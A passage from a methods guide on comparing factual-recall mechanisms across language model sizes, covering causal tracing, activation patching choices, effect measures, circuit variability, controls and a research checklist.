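One study built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Causal tracing identified the middle MLPs as important for recall, as earlier work had found, and the late MLPs at the final token as critical for shortcuts and guesses. A small model probably guesses more often, so the average trace could move from the late MLPs to the middle ones as models grow, even if recall and guessing each work the same way at every size.

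Researchers can drop facts whose answer overlaps with the subject's name or fits a stereotype about it, and keep only answers that stay consistent when the prompt is reworded. Saynova and colleagues required an answer to be among the top three candidates for at least five rephrased prompts. Confidence can still vary among the remaining facts, so it helps to compare the models within groups of similar confidence, as Park and Jo did.

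With invented facts, researchers could set each fact's frequency exactly, but the results may not carry over to real facts. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, finetuned four models on contradictory facts and then tried to switch the models' answers by patching. In OPT 2.7B, patching the best layer switched 67 per cent of the answers about invented people but only 30 per cent of those about real subjects. The other three models also had lower rates for real subjects. Invented facts are therefore better as a second test than as a replacement for real ones.

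### Choosing the intervention

Causal tracing usually adds noise to the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored several MLPs at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with the swap. The peak with noise was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers they restored together.

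Noise may put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. In the "Mary" and "John" task, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. Adding noise changed this to 26 per cent for the right name and 21 per cent for the wrong one. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered only about half of the model's original preference for the right name. When a name was swapped instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

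Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping rather than adding noise wherever possible, though they don't claim that results with noise are false. Swapping also helps when comparing model sizes because it doesn't require choosing a noise strength, and a strength that mildly confuses one model may completely disrupt another. However, both names must have the same number of tokens. Researchers can also swap the relation, for example by asking for a country's currency instead of its capital. If they swapped only the names, they would largely miss the heads that respond only to the relation.

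The prominence of the last subject token also depends partly on the outcome measure. One such measure, the logit difference, is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". After the swap in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLPs' total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times as large as at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference.

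Measuring effects in probability also hides parts that lower the right answer's score. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of only 0.03, restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. A model would therefore seem to have no such heads if the swap misled it almost completely.

#### An example with two models

Suppose researchers restore the same site in a small and a large model. The large model has the same probabilities as the one used earlier to explain the normalised effect.

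| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Corrupted probability | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Restored probability | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Total effect | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Indirect effect | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Normalised effect, by probability | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Normalised effect, by logit difference | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The site restores about 43 per cent of the lost probability in both models (0.15 ÷ 0.35 in the small model and 0.34 ÷ 0.80 in the large one). The raw indirect effect is more than twice as large in the large model because that model lost more probability.

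If each model chooses between only two answers, the logit difference in the last row is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. In the small model, the logit difference falls from −0.41 to −2.94 and recovers to −1.39, so the site restores 1.56 of the 2.54 points lost, or 61%. In the large model, the site restores 1.96 of 4.39 points, or 45%. By this measure, the site matters more in the small model.

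Depending on the measure, the same data can therefore show that the site becomes more important with size, less important, or neither. Researchers should choose a main measure before they see the results, and the normalised logit difference is a reasonable choice. They should also report the other measures, because a trend that appears in only one may be a product of that measure. They can divide the average indirect effect by the average total effect, instead of averaging the ratios for individual facts, so that facts with a tiny total effect don't distort the result.

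#### Patching the same share of each model

Restoring ten layers covers 21 per cent of GPT-2 XL but 36 per cent of GPT-J. The larger share could give GPT-J a stronger effect even if both models recall facts in the same way. It is better to restore the same proportion of layers in each model and plot the results by relative depth. Geva and colleagues kept the proportion roughly the same when they blocked attention.

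Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten MLPs together in GPT-2 XL, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs one by one. They suggest restoring single layers first, and groups only if the individual effects are small.

Circuits raise a similar problem, because a fixed number of connections is a much smaller share of a large model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures how much of a model's normalised logit difference is preserved by circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The area under this curve summarises the results without depending on one arbitrary cut-off. The benchmark compares methods, but researchers could use the same curves to compare model sizes. They should still report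 the number of connections alongside the share, since a larger model's circuit can have more connections but a smaller share of the total.

Because restoration and removal can disagree, for instance through self-repair, a study should use both.

### How much do pathways vary within one model?

A difference between two model sizes is meaningful only when compared with the variation within each model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

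Both circuits also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of them did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The researchers counted a failure only if the loss was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. In Qwen, the circuit for the object listed first preserved 93 per cent of the model's performance on questions about that object, but 27 per cent on questions about the eighth object.

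The four tasks don't include factual recall, so it's unclear whether circuits for facts vary as much. But if researchers had asked the small model about the first object and the large model about the eighth, they could have found two different circuits and mistakenly attributed the difference to size.

Different circuits can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task that only required copying a repeated sequence. They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Rarer tokens produced larger circuits, but the connections found only for rare tokens helped about as much with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at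 least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the extraction with equally common tokens produced different circuits.

A large model's circuit could be bigger just because its facts contain rarer words, without any extra step in the computation. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test than counting shared connections. In experiments by Rai and colleagues, the typical overlap was about the same whether both circuits in a pair worked on the other's prompts (0.54) or only one did (0.55).

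That test works only within one model, since a circuit from Pythia 410M consists of particular heads and MLPs that have no counterparts in Pythia 6.9B. But researchers can run the same test within each model and compare the outcomes, for example by checking whether the circuit for capitals also handles currencies. They can also repeat the extraction several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs.

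The way a circuit is tested also affects its measured accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, even though the search selected only some of them. In the copying task, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Deeper models have more connections per part, so the overestimate might grow with model size.

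### Controls and uncertainty

Testing part of a model on an unrelated task can show whether that part matters for factual recall or for almost everything. This question is still open for the first layer of Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic circuit that Rai and colleagues found preserved 92 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic but scored below zero on the box task, so it was specific to arithmetic.

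But a circuit that performs well on its intended task may still contain more than one mechanism. When the same researchers mixed the arithmetic and box prompts in equal parts, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. If a data set mixes several kinds of fact, the search could likewise combine separate pathways into one circuit. A larger model knows more kinds of fact, so its circuit could be larger because the list of facts used to find it is more varied. Researchers can check this by looking for a separate circuit for each relation.

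If a comparison finds no difference between sizes, the method may be too weak to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues guarded against this with a positive control, a case where they knew there was a difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. They confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different parts of the model, then showed that their method could detect the difference.

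Researchers should choose a layer or circuit using half of the facts and measure its effect on the other half, as Lu and colleagues did with experts. All wordings of a fact should stay in the same half. Larger models have more candidates to choose from, so if the same facts are used for both steps, the error from picking the best candidate can grow with model size. MIB uses a stricter split in the "Mary" and "John" task, where the private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

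If 500 facts come from only ten relations, they aren't 500 independent observations, so researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole relations as well as individual facts. Because every model answers the same questions, they can calculate the difference between two models on each fact before averaging, which removes variation that both models have in common. Adding more facts doesn't make up for having too few models, because a trend with size across five models still has only five data points.

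### A checklist

- Use at least four sizes from one family with the same training data and tokeniser, and several seeds where they exist.
- Compare the models after equal training and at equal accuracy.
- Report results for the shared facts and for each model's own facts.
- Test every fact in several wordings, and remove likely guesses.
- Match the facts on frequency and on confidence.
- Swap the subject, and use noise as a second test.
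- Report the raw effect and the normalised effect, by probability and by logit difference.
- Patch the same share of each model, and compare ranges of relative depth.
- Compare the difference between sizes with the differences between relations, wordings and repeated searches within each model.
- Include an unrelated task, a positive control, held-out facts and confidence intervals.

Some of these controls, especially multiple seeds, remain impractical for larger models. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing power, so the developers trained one copy of each model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but didn't release the checkpoints.

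Patching many checkpoints takes a lot of compute. Hakimi and colleagues considered it infeasible for 40 snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model and used a tracing method that needs less compute. That method doesn't work on Pythia, because Pythia's layers compute attention and the MLP in parallel. Researchers can't match frequencies exactly when developers keep the training data private, as most do. Zhang and Nanda tested their recommendations only on models with up to 6 billion parameters, so anyone who studies larger models should repeat the comparison between adding noise and swapping tokens.

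Researchers can estimate how much the random seed matters in the small Pythia models and check whether that variation grows or shrinks between 14 and 410 million parameters. If a difference between Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B is no larger than the differences between 410-million-parameter models trained with different seeds, they have little reason to attribute it to size.
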